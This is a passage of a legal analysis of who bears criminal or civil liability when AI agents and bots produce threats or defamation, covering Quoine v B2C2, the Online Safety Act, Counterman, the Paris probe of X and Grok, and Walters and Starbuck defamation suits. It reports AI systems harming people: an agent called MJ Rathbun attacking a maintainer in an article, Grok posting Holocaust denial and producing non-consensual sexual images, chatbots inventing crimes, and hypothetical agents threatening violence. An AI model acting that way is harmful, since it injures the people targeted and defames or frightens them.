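A Singapore court has decided whose knowledge counts when software acts alone, though in a contract dispute rather than a criminal case. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program that set prices automatically. In April 2017 a fault cut the exchange off from market price data, and B2C2's program sold the cryptocurrency ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

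In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a mistake and B2C2 knew it. No human at B2C2 had been watching the trades, so a majority of the Court of Appeal looked at the programmer's state of mind from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had set a fallback price of ten bitcoin per ether in case market data ran out. The majority found that he had not expected the program to trade with people who were mistaken about the price, so B2C2 won. Lord Mance, dissenting, would have asked what an honest and reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the circumstances.

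The majority's approach works because B2C2's program was deterministic, so the same inputs always produced the same output. The programmer had personally chosen the number ten, but nobody chose the sentence "He tried to protect his little fiefdom". As Just Security notes, generative models often respond differently to the same input, and even their makers cannot explain much of their behaviour. A programmer can know that a language model sometimes writes cruel things without knowing what it will write about Scott Shambaugh.

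It's also unclear who would count as the programmer of MJ Rathbun, which had several developers and could edit its own personality file. If a court focused on the deployer and followed *Quoine*, it would ask what they knew when they set up the agent and sent it instructions. That might show they were aware of a general risk, but on their account it wouldn't show they knew about the article. *Quoine* is also a civil case about mistaken prices, so a criminal court wouldn't have to follow its approach.

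### The assumed controller in British platform law

Britain has legislated on the mental state behind a bot's posts, though for a limited purpose. The *Online Safety Act 2023* requires social media platforms and search services to deal with illegal content, so they must judge whether a post is illegal. Under section 192, as enacted, a platform must treat a post as illegal if it has reasonable grounds to infer that every element of an offence is present, including the mental element, and no reasonable grounds to infer that a defence might succeed.

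When a bot or other automated tool wrote a post, the platform looks at the behaviour and state of mind of someone "who may be assumed to control the bot or tool". If the platform knows who actually controls it, it looks at that person's behaviour and state of mind instead.

Suppose an agent posts "I know where you live and I'm coming tonight". Moderators can remove the post without deciding whether software can intend anything. They can imagine someone posting those words through a bot and infer that this person meant to frighten the recipient. The section governs what platforms do with content and doesn't make the real deployer, who may have been asleep and innocent, guilty of anything. Its standard, "reasonable grounds to infer", is far below proof beyond reasonable doubt. A court trying the deployer would need evidence of the deployer's actual state of mind.

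Another provision of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, section 226, treats anyone who makes a content-generating tool available on a service as having control over what it generates. It too has a narrow purpose, to help identify who counts as the provider of certain services. A prosecutor could cite both sections as signs that Parliament expects a human to be responsible for automated content, but neither would make MJ Rathbun's deployer guilty of sending a threat.

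### When the defendant is a company

MJ Rathbun's deployer seems to have been a private individual, but many agents work for companies. A company has no mind of its own, so the law attributes people's mental states to it. American federal law does this through *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), which makes a company guilty if an employee commits a crime within the scope of their job and at least partly to benefit the company. This applies even if the employee is junior or disobeying company policy. But the prosecution must prove that the employee had the mental state required for the offence.

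Suppose a debt collection firm deploys an agent that threatens to break a debtor's legs. If a clerk saw the draft, understood it and let it go out because threats bring in money, the firm could be guilty along with the clerk. If nobody saw it, there may be no employee's crime to attribute to the firm. Calling the software an "agent" doesn't change this, because American common law reserves that term for persons. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a leading summary of agency law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it.

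Prosecutors have sometimes tried to establish a company's knowledge by combining what several people knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by using several smaller cheques at once, and the bank failed to file the legally required reports. A federal appeals court approved a jury instruction that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew, which is called the collective knowledge doctrine. At the debt collection firm, one engineer might know that the agent had threatened people in testing, while a manager knew that the firm had stopped reviewing its messages. Together, they knew enough to conclude that threats were likely to go out.

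Combining what different employees knew in this way is easier to defend than combining their intentions, because employees who each lack criminal intent don't have it as a group. The appeals court in *Bank of New England* also required proof that the bank had acted wilfully. In 2010 another federal appeals court refused to let the government combine different employees' knowledge to prove that a contractor had knowingly made false claims, though that was a civil case. A similar problem arises in defamation law, where courts must decide whose state of mind counts for actual malice. None of these decisions treats a warning in an agent's log as the company's knowledge if no employee read it.

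Under the identification doctrine, English law traditionally held that a company had a guilty mind only if someone senior enough to be its "directing mind and will" had one. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords held that the manager of a supermarket branch was too junior to qualify. This made large companies hard to convict, since their directors rarely handle the details of a crime.

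Parliament loosened this rule in the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. An organisation is now guilty of a listed economic crime, such as fraud, if a senior manager commits it while acting within their actual or apparent authority. A senior manager is someone with a significant role in running the whole organisation or a substantial part of it. The government's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, contained a clause extending the rule to all offences. Threats are not on the 2023 Act's list, so a prosecutor could use the rule for an agent's threat only if the extension was in force when the message was sent. Either way, a senior manager must have committed the offence, including its mental element, so the rule doesn't help if nobody in management knew what the agent was doing.

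Recklessness is easier to attribute to a company than intention, but it has still been hard to prove. Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after three people died in a Pinto whose fuel tank caught fire. According to Just Security, they argued that executives knew about the design flaw and decided to save money, but the jury acquitted the company. That case concerned a known fault in one part of a car, and it would probably be harder to prove that a model's maker knew of a risk as specific as a threat to a particular person.

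A company may instead face prosecution as an accomplice to its users. American law generally requires it to have wanted the crime to succeed. Just Security contrasts the prosecutions of Backpage, a classified advertising site, and FedEx. Backpage staff edited prostitution adverts to disguise them and coached advertisers on getting past moderation, and juries convicted some of the company's officers. FedEx kept shipping drugs for online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but it gave them the same service as everyone else. Prosecutors dropped the FedEx case four days into the trial without giving a reason, though the judge had reportedly doubted that they could prove the company's knowledge and intent. A developer that sells the same model to everyone looks more like FedEx, unless it adapts the product for people who want to threaten or abuse others.

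### The Paris investigation of X, xAI and Elon Musk

French investigators are examining many of these questions in the case of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI built. Grok answers users publicly on Musk's social network X, without a person approving each reply. The companies are both its developer and its deployer, and the people who prompt it are its users.

The case began in January 2025 with a different complaint. A member of parliament and a senior official reported that someone might be using X's algorithm for foreign interference, according to the Paris public prosecutor's office (Parquet de Paris, 2025). In July the office asked the gendarmerie, a national police force, to investigate X as a company and the individuals behind it. X denied the allegations and called the investigation "politically motivated", according to Hendrix (2026) in *Tracking the Paris Prosecutor's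 Investigation into Elon Musk's X*.

Grok became part of the French investigation of X in November 2025, after it wrote in a widely shared French post that the gas chambers at Auschwitz-Birkenau were designed for "disinfection with Zyklon B against typhus". Holocaust deniers often make this claim, and Holocaust denial is a crime in France. Grok later posted that its answer had been wrong and had been deleted, and pointed to evidence that Zyklon B killed more than a million people there (Petrequin, 2026, *French prosecutors summon Elon Musk over X’s alleged “complicity” in spreading child abuse materials*).

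Prosecutors widened the case again in January 2026, after users had got Grok to produce large numbers of sexualised images of real people without their consent. According to prosecutors, some showed minors and victims of a fire at Crans-Montana, in Switzerland, and users could also generate hate speech and material glorifying crimes against humanity (Reuters, 2026). Experts the prosecutors consulted said safeguards could have prevented this.

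On 3 February officers searched X's Paris offices, with Europol present. The Parquet de Paris (2026) announced that it had summoned Musk and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, to voluntary interviews on 20 April, as the people who had run X in fact and in law at the relevant time. It said its approach was "constructive" and aimed to bring X into line with French law. X called the search "staged" and the allegations "baseless".

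In March the Paris prosecutors also wrote to the US Justice Department and stock market regulator, suggesting that someone might have orchestrated the deepfake controversy to raise the value of X and xAI before a planned stock market listing. The Justice Department reportedly replied in a letter that it would not help, and called the French requests an attempt to draw it into a "politically charged criminal proceeding". Musk welcomed the reported refusal, saying "This needs to stop." The prosecutors said they knew of no such letter and stressed their judicial independence, according to CP24's *Paris prosecutors reject accusation in rift with Musk over X probe* (2026).

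Neither Musk nor Yaccarino appeared for interview on 20 April. *Elon Musk skips probe as France investigates X* (Turki, 2026) reported Musk's absence. They were not obliged to attend, as *France opens judicial probe into Musk and X after interview no-show* (Bernama, 2026) points out, and the investigation could continue without them.

On 7 May the Parquet de Paris (2026) announced that it had opened a judicial investigation the day before, which put investigating judges in charge. It asked the judges to summon Musk, Yaccarino, X Corp, X AI and X.AI Holdings Corp, hear their observations and place them under formal investigation. If they didn't come, the judges could issue a warrant that would also place them under formal investigation, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). Formal investigation, or *mise en examen*, requires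 serious or consistent evidence that the person took part in an offence. It is neither a conviction nor a decision to hold a trial.

Musk replied the next day in a post in French, calling the magistrates "faker than a chocolate euro" and adding a homophobic joke, according to AFP's *Musk rants at French prosecutors probing his X platform* (2026).

Little has become public since. In August, *La justice française repart à l'offensive contre Elon Musk et X* (Godard, 2026) relayed unconfirmed press reports that magistrates wanted to treat X as a co-author of its users' offences. X can currently claim the protection that French and European law gives to hosts that play no active part in selecting or approving content. That protection fits Grok's posts poorly, because a company in the same group built the system that wrote them.

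Later that month, Noude (2026) reported in *Elon Musk* that Johanna Brousse, head of the prosecutor's cybercrime section, was calling in a forthcoming book for Musk to be placed under formal investigation. This suggests the judges had not yet taken that step, which her office had requested in May.

### What the French prosecutors would have to prove

The request of 6 May lists nine groups of suspected offences. Three concern images or speech that Grok may have produced or helped to spread:

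- complicity in possessing sexual images of minors, and in distributing them as an organised group
- distributing sexual deepfakes of people who had not consented
- denial of crimes against humanity, "facilitated" by Grok

The other six concern personal data, private correspondence, interference with data systems, data extraction and running a platform for illicit transactions. They have less to do with who is responsible for an AI system's words.

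Under the French Penal Code, a serious or intermediate offence requires intention unless a statute says that carelessness is enough. An accomplice must have helped "knowingly". Knowledge appears to be easier to prove than the purpose American law usually requires, so a company in FedEx's position might face a greater risk of conviction in France than in the United States. A company tried in France, whether French or foreign, is guilty only if its governing bodies or representatives committed the offence on its behalf. Executives' knowledge could therefore affect both their own guilt and the company's.

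The users who asked Grok for the sexual images are human offenders, and prosecutors can argue that X or xAI knowingly helped them. Quartz (2026) reports an allegation that Musk and X knew people were using Grok to produce Holocaust denial and deepfakes. If prosecutors can prove that they knew, and that the companies left the tool running anyway, they will have something close to the mental element of complicity. The defence would probably argue that knowing about misuse in general is different from knowingly assisting a particular user.

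The experts' evidence about safeguards is weaker evidence of intention. A company can leave out a safeguard through carelessness, which isn't enough for an offence that requires intention. Prosecutors also linked an alleged change in X's child protection software in 2025 to an 81.4% fall between June and October in the reports about France that X sent to an American child protection centre. That change could also have been careless, but it would be much stronger evidence if someone at X had warned of the consequences and executives had gone ahead. The theory about the stock market listing would be stronger still, since it would give the companies a reason to want the scandal, but prosecutors have so far only suggested it.

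The Auschwitz post is closer to the MJ Rathbun problem. Even if a user's question prompted it, asking a question isn't denying the Holocaust, and nobody has identified a human who wrote or approved the answer. The word "facilitated" in the prosecutor's list doesn't specify who allegedly denied the Holocaust. To convict Musk, the prosecution would probably need to show that he knew Grok was making such claims and meant it to continue, or that someone at his direction had configured it to make them. Yaccarino is a less likely defendant on this part of the case because she left X in July 2025, months before investigators took up the post.

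The best evidence of what anyone knew would be internal messages, test results and staff complaints. Much of it is probably in the United States, so the mental element would be harder to prove if American authorities refused to help.

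## Threats

Police questioned Jeffry van der Goot, a Dutch software developer who uses "they", after a bot on their Twitter account posted "I seriously want to kill people" about an upcoming event in Amsterdam in February 2015. The bot took random pieces of Van der Goot's old tweets and tried to join them into new sentences, according to Sophos' *Robot tweets “I seriously want to kill people”, prompts police response*. A student known as Wxcafe had developed the bot, and Van der Goot deployed it under their own name. Splinter's *After Twitter bot makes death threat, its owner gets questioned by police* reported that it was replying to another bot when it posted the threat.

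Officers visited Van der Goot and asked them to delete the bot, and Van der Goot agreed. Most of the public account comes from Van der Goot. Digital Journal's *Police question man after Twitter bot makes death threats* quotes Van der Goot as saying "apparently I'm responsible for what the bot says", because it used their name and words. That was their impression after talking to police officers. Journalists reported no arrest, charge or court ruling, and the police do not seem to have said publicly whether they suspected a crime.

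Van der Goot told the *Guardian* that it made no sense to treat the output of a random generator as their own threat, though they accepted that "it is possible that something bad can come out of it". A prosecutor would be interested in that remark, but Van der Goot made it after the police visit, so it doesn't show what they had considered beforehand.

### What makes a statement a true threat

The US First Amendment does not protect true threats, meaning statements that convey a serious intent to commit unlawful violence. The Supreme Court first distinguished such threats from protected speech in *Watts v. United States* (1969). Robert Watts had told an anti-war rally that if the army ever made him carry a rifle, the first man he wanted in his sights was President Johnson. A jury convicted him of threatening the president, but the Court reversed the conviction, calling the remark political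 hyperbole. It relied on the remark's context, its conditional wording and the listeners' laughter.

*Virginia v. Black* (2003) concerned a state law against burning a cross to intimidate people. The Court upheld the ban and said that a speaker can make a true threat without planning to carry it out. But the law also let juries treat any cross burning as evidence of intent to intimidate, and four justices found that provision unconstitutional because it ignored context. The Court's definition of true threats covered statements in which the speaker "means to communicate" a serious intent to commit violence. Lower courts disagreed for the next twenty years about whether those words required proof of what the speaker intended.

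An agent's message can be a true threat even if the agent intends nothing. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court said that whether a statement is a threat depends on what it conveys to the recipient. If the account looks like a person's, the recipient may well fear that person, but if it openly belongs to a bot, the defence would argue that nobody could reasonably expect software to carry out a physical attack.

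The prosecution could answer that readers would assume a human was behind the bot. The Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Nformangum* (2026) gives this some support. Isaac Nformangum had left a voicemail for Senator Ted Cruz saying that it was every American's civic duty to see Cruz and his colleagues killed. He argued that he had never said he would do it himself. The court held that a reasonable listener would count him among those Americans, but it distinguished his message from those that only urge others to commit violence.

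### From *Elonis* to *Counterman*

Anthony Elonis wrote on Facebook that he would not rest until his estranged wife's body was "soaked in blood and dying from all the little cuts". He said such posts were rap lyrics. Prosecutors charged him under 18 U.S.C. § 875(c), a federal statute that prohibits sending threats across state lines but does not specify a mental state. The judge told the jury to consider how a reasonable person would expect others to take the posts.

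In *Elonis v. U.S.* (2015), the Supreme Court held that this amounted to negligence, which was not enough to convict. It would be enough if Elonis had wanted to threaten someone or had known that people would see the posts as threats. The Court did not decide whether recklessness would be enough. Because the Court was interpreting a federal statute, its ruling did not settle what the Constitution required of state laws. An appeals court later upheld Elonis's conviction, finding that the faulty instruction had made no difference.

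The constitutional question reached the Court eight years later. Between 2014 and 2016, Billy Counterman sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a local singer in Colorado whom he had never met. She never replied and repeatedly blocked him, but he opened new accounts and kept writing. Some messages were banal ("Good morning sweetheart"). Others suggested that he was watching her, and a few were hostile, such as "Staying in cyber life is going to kill you." She had trouble sleeping, stopped walking alone and cancelled some performances.

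Colorado charged Counterman under a stalking law that covers repeated messages causing serious emotional distress. The prosecution had to show only that a reasonable person would find his messages threatening, and the jury convicted him. The Supreme Court set aside the judgment by seven votes to two. It held that the state must prove at least recklessness in a true-threats case, which here means the defendant knew of a substantial risk that people would take his messages as threats of violence and sent them anyway.

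In her majority opinion, Justice Elena Kagan accepts that a threat does the same harm whatever its sender was thinking. She requires proof of a culpable mental state so that other people aren't deterred from lawful speech. Speakers can't always tell how a jury will read an angry remark, and they may fear a mistaken verdict or the cost of a trial. If negligence were enough for a conviction, some of them would hold back things they have every right to say. The requirement gives them a margin for error, but it also lets some real threats go unpunished.

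This argument could also have led the Court to require purpose or knowledge, which would have protected speakers even more. The majority thought each higher standard would make threats harder to prosecute while adding less and less protection for lawful speech. It also considered reckless speakers blameworthy, because they know they may terrify someone and speak anyway. The Court already used recklessness in defamation cases brought by public figures, and saw no reason to protect threats more than libels. It requires intent for incitement, but mainly because incitement is so close to political protest.

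The majority's concern about self-censorship does not apply neatly to AI agents, because a deployer who has written nothing has no words of their own to censor. Fear of prosecution might still stop people from using agents to publish anything controversial, although it is unsettled whether an AI system's output is protected speech.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that Colorado had used the wrong test, and that recklessness was enough in a stalking case, where repeated unwanted contact makes an innocent mistake less likely. For threats in general, she would have required the speaker to intend a threat or be substantially certain that people would take the words as one. She relied on *Black* and centuries of threat laws, and cited Charles Evers, a civil rights leader who told a crowd that people who broke a boycott would get their necks broken. The Court had protected his speeches in 1982,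 and she argued that he would have lost under a recklessness rule. Under her approach, prosecutors could hardly ever convict an absent deployer over a single post, though they might have a better chance if the agent had pestered one person for weeks.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett, dissenting with Justice Clarence Thomas, would have kept the reasonable-person test. She thought it already protected speakers, because a statement counts as a true threat only if a reasonable listener who knew the whole context would take it seriously. She called the choice of recklessness a "Goldilocks judgment" and warned that it would also make civil restraining orders harder for victims to get. She added that, because recklessness depends on the speaker's awareness of the risk, "a devious speaker may strategically disclaim such awareness". Deployers can avoid awareness more easily, because they can stop reading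 what their agents write.

### How courts have applied *Counterman*

*Counterman* has changed less than many scholars expected. *True Threats, Public Safety, and Free Speech* (Birnholtz and Kugler, 2026) found that the ruling had not led federal courts to overturn any convictions. Some state courts have vacated convictions because juries received the wrong instructions. Most states that have considered the question do not apply *Counterman* to protective orders, so a victim in those states might get a protective order against a deployer even if prosecutors could not convict the deployer.

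In January 2026 the Seventh Circuit adopted recklessness as the standard for § 875(c), according to Casemine's *Recklessness Is the Mens Rea for 18 U.S.C. § 875(c)*. The defendant had named a Chicago abortion clinic and a date on which he would "slaughter and murder" anyone he found there. Several other federal appeals courts have read the statute the same way.

Washington's Supreme Court applied *Counterman* in March 2026 to the case of Turner Calloway, whom a jury had convicted of threatening to kill a friend. The jury instructions had used the test of what a reasonable person in his position would have foreseen. The court held that this was a negligence standard and told a lower court to decide whether the mistake was harmless. It left the state's harassment law in place because judges can give juries the correct test in future. The Washington Appellate Project's *Application for Extension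 of Time To File Petition* (2026) asked the U.S. Supreme Court for more time to challenge that part of the decision. *Counterman* sets only the minimum mental state required, and one Washington justice would have read the state's law as requiring knowledge.

### Who sent it, who understood it and who took the risk

Counterman, Nformangum and Calloway were all accused of speaking or typing their own threats. *Counterman* therefore assumes that one person sent the message, understood what it said and took the risk that it would frighten someone. When an AI agent produces the message, a court has to consider each of these three points separately.

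Whether a deployer sent a threat depends partly on attribution, but also on knowledge. In *Nformangum* both sides accepted, as the parties in *Elonis* had, that a defendant under § 875(c) "must know that he is transmitting a communication". A deployer who tells an agent to blog will often know that it will transmit communications in general, but it is less clear whether that is enough or whether the deployer must know about the particular message.

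Understanding the contents is a bigger obstacle because the sealed-envelope footnote in *Counterman* makes it a separate requirement. The footnote's second example, which the U.S. Supreme Court calls "fairly preposterous", is a foreigner who conveys a threat in English without knowing what the words mean. The Court applied recklessness to how other people will take the message, and did not say that a defendant could also be reckless about what the message contained.

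The risk is easier to separate from the other two points because a deployer can know that an agent tends to threaten people without knowing that it has just threatened someone.

### Four deployers

Suppose an agent like MJ Rathbun tells a maintainer, "Merge my code by Friday or I'll burn your house down with you in it." The account looks like a person's, and the maintainer is terrified.

If the deployer ordered the threat, the agent was their instrument. The deployer knew the gist of the message, which should be enough for criminal intent even if they never saw the text. A vaguer order is harder to prosecute. "Get him to change his mind, whatever it takes" does not ask for violence, so the prosecution would need other evidence that the deployer recognised the agent might make a threat.

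Suppose the agent holds every message for ten minutes before posting it, and the deployer reads this one and does not stop it. The deployer knew the contents, and a jury could easily infer recklessness, since almost anyone would see that a threat to burn a person alive might frighten that person. A deployer who sincerely took it for an obvious joke would still have a defence under *Counterman*, however foolish the belief. The defence might also argue that the deployer did not send anything, because letting a timer run out looks more like a failure to act than clicking an "approve" button does, and a failure to act is usually criminal only where there is a legal duty to act. The prosecution would reply that the deployer built the arrangement and gave the agent its account, so running the arrangement was an act.

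The hardest case is a deployer who never read the message but had seen the agent threaten other people. They knew what the agent might do and left it running, which is strong evidence of recklessness, although a court would still have to decide how likely and specific the risk had to be. The defence would argue that the deployer, like someone who delivers a sealed envelope, did not know what the message said.

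The prosecution could say that the courier in that example had no reason to suspect anything. If a courier has already delivered three threatening letters for the same client and deliberately avoids finding out what is in a fourth, a court may treat him as knowing what it contains. This argument is strongest against a deployer who stopped reading the agent's logs because they thought another threat was highly probable. It is much weaker if the agent had made two threats in ten thousand messages.

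A more ambitious argument is that recklessness about the contents should be enough. The footnote in *Counterman* records a point that nobody disputed, so the Court had no need to examine it closely. The majority's reasons arguably support the prosecution too, because someone who knowingly leaves a threatening agent running is not an honest speaker who has misjudged a remark. But a court would have to go beyond existing law to accept this argument, and judges are wary of applying a new extension of criminal liability to the defendant before them. A conviction is possible but would be vulnerable on appeal.

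A deployer who never read the message and had no warning is not guilty of making a threat under *Counterman*, because nobody can consciously disregard a risk they have not noticed. A more careful person might have tested the agent or limited whom it could contact, but failing to do so is negligence at most. Van der Goot seems to have been in this position. Anyone who runs a random text generator knows in a general way that it could produce almost anything, and after the incident a security analyst warned that the owners of such bots have "little control over what will be said", as Digital Journal reported. But a warning about bots in general is much weaker evidence of recklessness than an earlier threat from the deployer's own bot.

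### The British offence

Since January 2024, section 181 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* has made it an offence in England, Wales and Northern Ireland to send a message that conveys a threat of death or serious harm, which includes grievous bodily harm, rape and serious financial loss. The sender must either intend someone who encounters the message to fear that the threat will be carried out, or be reckless about causing that fear; negligence is not enough. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

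The offence fits cases involving agents better than American law does. A person also "sends" a message by causing someone or something else to send it, and it does not matter who created the content. A prosecutor could therefore argue that a deployer caused the threat by running the agent with access to an account, though the defence could still dispute causation. It also does not matter whether the recipient fears violence from the sender or from somebody else, which weakens the argument that software cannot carry out a threat such as burning down a house.

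The section does not expressly require the sender to know what the message says, whereas section 179, on false messages, requires knowledge that the information is false. That difference would help a prosecutor whose defendant had seen earlier threats but not the latest one. In English law a person is reckless if they are aware of a risk and unreasonably take it, as the House of Lords held in *R v G* (2003), and a deployer can be aware that an unread message may frighten someone. The wording also leaves room for the defence to argue that Parliament is presumed not to intend to punish people without a guilty mind, and that a guilty mind includes knowing what one is sending.

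The sender must have the required mental state "at the time of sending", so here too anything a deployer learns afterwards is relevant only to later messages.

The Act does not treat the provider of an internet service as the sender of messages that people send through it, which protects social networks and email companies. A company that rents out agents might claim the same protection, but its claim would be weaker if its own agent had written the threat. If a company commits the offence, any director or manager whose neglect led to it is also guilty. A manager could therefore be convicted for something close to carelessness, but only if the prosecution had first proved that the company was at least reckless.

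British prosecutors can also use section 127 of the Communications Act 2003, which covers "menacing" messages and carries lower penalties. The sender must intend the message to be menacing or be aware that it may frighten a reasonable member of the public, according to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Communications Offences*. The test comes from the case of Paul Chambers, who joked on Twitter about blowing up an airport and eventually won his appeal. The offence is complete when the message is sent, even if nobody receives it, so it could cover a threat that one bot sends to another.

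### The Dutch offence

Dutch law requires intention but defines it broadly. Under Article 285 of the Dutch Criminal Code, the prosecution must show that the threat reached the person it was aimed at and could reasonably make them afraid. The defendant's intention must cover both points. Intention includes knowingly accepting a considerable chance of the result (conditional intent), but not carelessness.

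Defendants cannot escape conviction just by denying that they meant to threaten anyone. During a football match in 2016, Ferdi T hung a doll of the goalkeeper Kenneth Vermeer from a balcony with a noose around its neck. He told the court he thought it was funny and had not meant it as a threat, but the judges sentenced him to community service (DutchNews.nl, 2016). *Judgment on posting violent content on Facebook* (Stapel, 2019) describes how another Dutch court convicted an anti-racism activist in 2019 over two altered pictures on Facebook. One showed him in a hat with the words "Sinterklaas Sniper". The other put Sinterklaas, the Dutch Saint Nicholas, in President Kennedy's place moments before the assassination.

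Both men had chosen what to display, so the judges could draw conclusions from what any viewer would have understood. They could not have done this with Van der Goot, because he had not chosen the bot's sentence. A prosecutor would also have struggled to identify a victim, since the bot named nobody and, according to Tech Monitor, Van der Goot said the tweet was not directed at the other account. The prosecutor would have had to prove that Van der Goot had knowingly accepted a considerable chance of a threat, but the tweet looks more like a rare accident of word order. The case would have been much stronger if the bot had threatened people before and Van der Goot had left it running.

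## Defamation

MJ Rathbun's article contained no threat, so any case against the agent's deployer would probably be for defamation, which means damaging someone's reputation with a false statement of fact. Defamation, called libel when it is written, is mainly a civil matter, although some American states and many other countries also treat it as a crime.

In the United States, a defamation claimant generally must show that the defendant communicated a false and damaging statement about them to someone else, that the defendant was at fault, and that harm resulted. Lawyers call this communication "publication", but a letter to one person is enough, as law professor Eugene Volokh explains in Frazier and Volokh's *Scaling Laws* (2025). Fault is the difficult element when an AI system generated the statement.

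### Actual malice and negligence

In 1960 the *New York Times* printed a fundraising appeal for Martin Luther King's legal defence. It misstated several details of how the authorities in Montgomery, Alabama, had treated protesters. L. B. Sullivan, the city commissioner who supervised the police, sued the paper, and a jury awarded him $500,000. The US Supreme Court reversed the judgment in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964). It held that public officials who sue over criticism of their official conduct must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The term does not refer to spite. The Court later applied the rule to public figures as well.

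*St. Amant v. Thompson* (1968) explained what counts as reckless. On television, a candidate for office had read out a union member's accusation against a deputy sheriff without checking it. The Court held that the claimant had to show the candidate "in fact entertained serious doubts" about its truth, and that failing to check was not enough. But defendants cannot win just by swearing that they believed the story. A jury may infer serious doubts if they made it up, took it from an anonymous phone call, or published something wildly improbable. The claimant must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, which is more than civil courts usually require but less than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

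Private individuals have less to prove. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), a magazine had called a Chicago lawyer a "Communist-fronter" and falsely implied that he had a criminal record. The Court let states set a lower standard for private claimants as long as they required some fault, and most states chose negligence. A private claimant who proves only negligence can recover compensation for actual injury, but on matters of public concern must prove actual malice to get punitive damages or damages that the law presumes. The Constitution may permit strict liability for false statements about purely private matters, but almost every state still requires proof of negligence.

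### Finding the person who knew

The *New York Times* had stories in its files that contradicted an advertisement it published, but nobody had checked the advertisement against them. The Supreme Court held that this did not prove the newspaper "knew" the advertisement was false. The state of mind had to be "brought home" to the people in the organisation responsible for publishing it.

This part of *Sullivan* is a problem for anyone suing over an AI system's output. A language model may have been trained on court records showing that its accusation is false, but the presence of those records, like that of the stories in the newspaper's files, doesn't mean that anyone at the company knew it was false.

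A claimant suing over a chatbot's false statement has to find someone who learned of that particular falsehood and could have done something about it, or show that someone designed the system to produce it. In a newspaper case, the claimant can question the reporter who wrote the story and the editor who approved it, but no employee sees a chatbot's answer before the user does. The engineers know that the system makes mistakes, but not that it has just made one about this person. A lawyer in the complaints department may know about the mistake but have no control over the model.

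### *Walters v. OpenAI*

Mark Walters is an American radio host who campaigns for gun rights. In 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked OpenAI's ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group that both men were associated with. ChatGPT falsely said the lawsuit accused Walters of embezzling the foundation's money. Riehl found within about 90 minutes that the claim was false and never published it. Walters sued OpenAI, and in May 2025 a Georgia judge, Tracie Cason, ruled for the company without a trial.

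Cason's first ground was that the answer had no defamatory meaning. The test in Georgia is whether a reader could reasonably have understood the statement as describing "actual facts", according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025). Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before and had read OpenAI's warnings that it could be wrong. AEI, an American think tank, notes that ChatGPT had also told him it could not open the link he gave it and had no information from the period when the lawsuit was filed. Cason concluded that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have believed the accusation without checking it.

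Walters also failed to prove negligence. He offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently, and argued instead that it was careless to release a product that the company knew would make things up. Cason replied that this would amount to strict liability, because OpenAI would have to pay for every mistaken answer however much care it took. She considered Walters a public figure on this subject, so he also had to prove actual malice. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had made "industry-leading" efforts to prevent such errors, and Walters did not contest that evidence.

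He would have lost on damages anyway, because he admitted that he had suffered no harm and had not asked for the retraction that Georgia law requires before a claimant can seek punitive damages. In *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Goldman thinks the claim was so weak that the ruling gives little guidance for stronger ones. Goldman also worries about the court's reliance on industry standards, because a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets its own.

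The reasoning about warnings in *Walters* is the most open to challenge. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025) reports that Walters's lawyers compared OpenAI to a neighbourhood gossip who repeats a story while admitting that it may be false. American courts generally don't excuse people who pass on an accusation as a rumour. Volokh gives the example of an employer who thinks an accusation against a job applicant is only 60% likely to be true and hires somebody else. A warning that an answer may contain errors does little for that applicant. Connor reported for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle that a Munich court rejected a similar argument from Google about its AI search summaries, though Google said it would appeal. *Walters* is easier to defend if it depends on what Riehl personally knew, but most people who look up a name are not investigating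 whether the chatbot's answer is false.

### *Starbuck v. Google*

Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and conservative activist, alleges in his complaint that he warned Google long before he sued. Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, had to treat his allegations as true at this stage of the case. In December 2023, Starbuck learned that Google's chatbot Bard was linking him to a white supremacist and would argue for his execution when asked. He complained in a post on X that tagged Google and its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and a Google employee contacted him the same day.

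In February 2024 Google merged Bard into its newer system, Gemini, and Starbuck complained on X again. Two days later the employee wrote that she had tried and failed to help him and had submitted her resignation. Starbuck wrote to Google on 31 July and 12 August 2025, and its legal department received both letters.

The lawsuit concerns 22 statements that Google's AI products allegedly made between 14 August and 17 October 2025, after all of those complaints. They included claims that Starbuck had been accused of raping a minor, had a conviction for violating a restraining order, and had shot a man in the leg. Google does not claim that any of the statements is true. It asked the Delaware Superior Court to dismiss the case, but Judge Meghan Adams refused on 24 July 2026.

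Google objected, among other things, that Starbuck had not identified who received the statements. His complaint relied partly on output from Google's own AI, which allegedly stated that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 unique users. Google replied that Starbuck could not claim that the AI habitually produced falsehoods and also rely on it for this figure. Adams accepted the figure for the time being because the AI might have tracked its users and reported the number correctly. Starbuck had also described a woman who asked him about assault allegations and a stranger who believed that he had taken part in the January 2021 Capitol riot, both because of the AI's output. His lawyer conceded that these people would eventually have to be named and questioned.

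The figure of 2.8 million is poor evidence because it came from the chatbot, which could have invented it as it invented criminal convictions. Google's records of what its systems told users would be much better evidence. Those records may also show how many of the 22 answers went only to Starbuck or people helping him, which matters because a statement made only to its subject isn't published.

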